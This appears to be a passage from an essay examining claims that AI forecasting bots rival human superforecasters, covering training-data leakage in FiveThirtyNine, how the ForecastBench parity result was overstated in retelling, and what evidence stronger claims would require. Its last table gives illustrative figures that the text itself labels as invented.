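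GPT-4o's training data was another source of leakage. Phan and colleagues had assumed that it ended in October 2023. Danny Halawi, a co-author of ForecastBench, pointed out that it included news of Mike Johnson becoming speaker of the US House of Representatives at the end of that month, which was the subject of one of the Metaculus questions. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 9/16/24* (2024) adds that it seemed to include news of an earthquake in November.

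Halawi then ran the bot's published code on 324 questions that had all opened after November 2023:

| Test | FiveThirtyNine | Metaculus crowd |
|---|---|---|
| 177 original questions, accuracy (higher is better) | 87.7% | 87.0% |
| The same questions, Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0999 | 0.0952 |
| The same questions, Brier score after rescaling | 0.0934 | 0.0952 |
| 324 newer questions, Brier score | 0.195 | 0.141 |

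The newer questions were harder for the crowd as well, so only the gap between the two columns matters. Always answering 50 per cent would score 0.25. The crowd improved on that by 0.109 and the bot by 0.055, about half as much. Halawi's rerun used the same search method, so any remaining leakage from it would have helped the bot. But he did the rerun alone and reported it on social media, and a LessWrong commenter sensibly wanted someone else to repeat it.

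Users also found forecasts that could not be right. The bot gave Iran a 35 per cent chance of having a nuclear weapon before 2030 but only 30 per cent before 2040, although anything that happens before 2030 also happens before 2040. It gave a 15 per cent chance that two California teams would meet in basketball's NBA finals, which is impossible because all of California's teams play in the same half of the league. The critics went looking for such failures, so these examples are weak evidence of the bot's average accuracy, but they make it harder to believe that its reasoning matched a good crowd's.

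*Contra papers claiming superhuman AI forecasting*, by FutureSearch, examined this claim and three similar ones. FutureSearch, which builds a competing system, thought that AI could already beat average and even experienced forecasters, but that no autonomous system was likely to be close to the accuracy of the crowd or of the top 2 per cent of Metaculus users. Metaculus, in *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking*, called the bot's methodology "highly contested" and said that AI did not yet match experienced forecasters.

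The claim had spread much faster than the corrections. A thread announcing it on X drew more than half a million views within two days. The Decoder's *CAIS claims their AI forecaster "FiveThirtyNine" beats human experts* reported that a study showed the bot surpassing groups of human forecasters, although Phan and colleagues had written that it performed "roughly the same". The LessWrong version of the announcement was milder than the one on the center's website, introducing FiveThirtyNine as "an AI forecasting bot" without the word "superhuman".

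Later systems have come much closer to the best people. Wilson reports that by summer 2026 the Metaculus bot team was almost level with the Pros. Researchers have also become more careful about how they describe the people they compare systems with. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models seemed to beat the Metaculus crowd but did significantly worse than a group of experts. The paper originally called those experts "superforecasters", and the author later changed the term to "expert forecasters".

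### How the parity finding travelled

The first headlines announcing AI superforecasters in July 2026 came before the ForecastBench finding they seem to describe. Astral Codex Ten published "The AI Superforecasters Are Here" on 2 July, but the post was more cautious than its title. It concluded that the best people and the best bots were "too close to clearly tell apart", with people perhaps very slightly ahead outside finance. Lightning Rod's company blog post *AI reaches human superforecaster range*, which used results from 6 July, also had a title that was stronger than its text. The text described the gap as "beginning to close" and still ranked the superforecasters' median first.

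On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had "likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench". The headline included the qualifications "likely" and "on ForecastBench", but the most important caveat, the age of the human forecasts, appeared below it. According to Good Judgment, the institute wrote on X that several models were "now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters" and put the caveats further down the thread. People who read only the first post could easily mistake a failure to find a difference for evidence of equality.

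Commentators then kept some qualifications and dropped others. In August de Neufville wrote that AI had "probably" reached parity on ForecastBench, and explained that parity here meant being statistically indistinguishable. The summary is fair but doesn't mention the age of the human forecasts. In September the Hindustan Times wrote that an analysis "suggested" parity "on an evolving set of forecasting questions". That describes the AI systems accurately, but readers would naturally assume the superforecasters had been answering the new questions too.

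The finding appeared in an article headlined "Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters". The headline mainly referred to a bot's victory in the Metaculus Cup, but reporting the two results together made each seem to confirm the other. Further down, the article noted that the cup's human entrants were not necessarily the world's best and that a four-month contest cannot test forecasts over several years.

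Astral Codex Ten later wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. This version dropped the word "likely", changed parity to "equal or beat", and cited ForecastBench as an example, whereas the earlier claim had been limited to ForecastBench. The institute had written that its results fitted parity better than an AI lead.

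The same post adds caveats about other kinds of forecasting. Decision-makers often want conditional forecasts, such as how crime would change if a city cut its police budget. The Forecasting Research Institute tested these about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute still thought AI was behind top superforecasters on conditional forecasts. AI's ability to forecast cause and effect, AI progress and the distant future also remains largely untested or doubtful.

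Dominus, after reanalysing the benchmark's data, distinguished the finding from its retelling: "The quarrel here is not with FRI's claim." Leaving out the date of the human forecasts did the most harm, because a reader who does not know that they are two years old will misunderstand what the benchmark compared. Leaving "likely" out of the claim of "parity" makes a reader only a little too confident.

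Sceptics also simplified the results. In July Good Judgment cited Metaculus as reporting that its Pros led the bots in every quarterly competition "by a large margin". That was a reasonable description of the contests up to mid-2025, but not of the spring 2026 contest, in which the two teams finished almost level.

### What superforecasters expected a win to mean

In the institute's February 2026 survey, conducted before such a result happened, superforecasters expected AI to beat the benchmark sooner than the other groups did, but many doubted that this would show better forecasting. Good Judgment quotes one superforecaster who thought the score measured how well a model predicts "in comparison to the public and to generalists" and was not meant as a specific comparison with superforecasters.

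Others pointed to the old human baseline, the large number of AI entries, and the many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data matters more than judgement. The institute's full report summarised these doubts, but its blog post about the survey said only that the significance of the achievement "is debated".

By contrast, another superforecaster thought that beating the median would be much harder than being competitive, and that the last bit of improvement would be "brutally hard" because it takes excellent calibration and restraint across many odd kinds of question. Good Judgment chose which answers to quote, so they may overrepresent doubters. But the respondents gave their reasons five months before the parity announcement, so they weren't making excuses after a defeat.

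### The evidence each claim needs

In forecasting, the weakest claim of superhuman performance already has good support. Bastani and colleagues found in 2025 that many models outscored the public's median forecast, which is probably more accurate than most individuals' forecasts. Claims that AI outperforms the best team need a harder test. Good Judgment proposes a continuing public competition in which decision-makers nominate the questions and both sides update their forecasts. The company would benefit from the publicity, but the design would let a team work as it normally does.

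Replacing a forecasting firm takes more than winning that competition. Good Judgment points out that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, while most of its clients want a probability distribution over several outcomes and the reasons behind it. Clients also need help deciding which questions to ask.

The figures in the last column below are invented.

| Claim | Comparator and conditions | A sentence the evidence would justify |
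|---|---|---|
| Better than most people | A representative sample of adults who answer the same questions alone, with clear instructions and a reason to try | "The system scored higher than 85 per cent of adults on these questions." |
| Better than a typical professional | Practising professionals working in their own specialism with their usual time and tools; judges who do not know who did the work; a separate count of serious mistakes | "On routine cases, the system was right more often than the median practitioner and made fewer serious mistakes." |
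| Better than the best team | An established team, chosen for its earlier results, that can confer, update and use AI; the same questions at the same time; enough questions to measure a small gap | "On 2,000 questions from clients, the system beat the strongest available team by 3 points (95 per cent interval: 1 to 5)." |
| Able to replace the institution | The whole institution over several years, including emergencies; the system must also gather data, choose questions, check its work and explain it, with the full cost counted on both sides | "In a three-year trial, the system and a staff of 20 did all the centre's work at least as well, including during record storms." |
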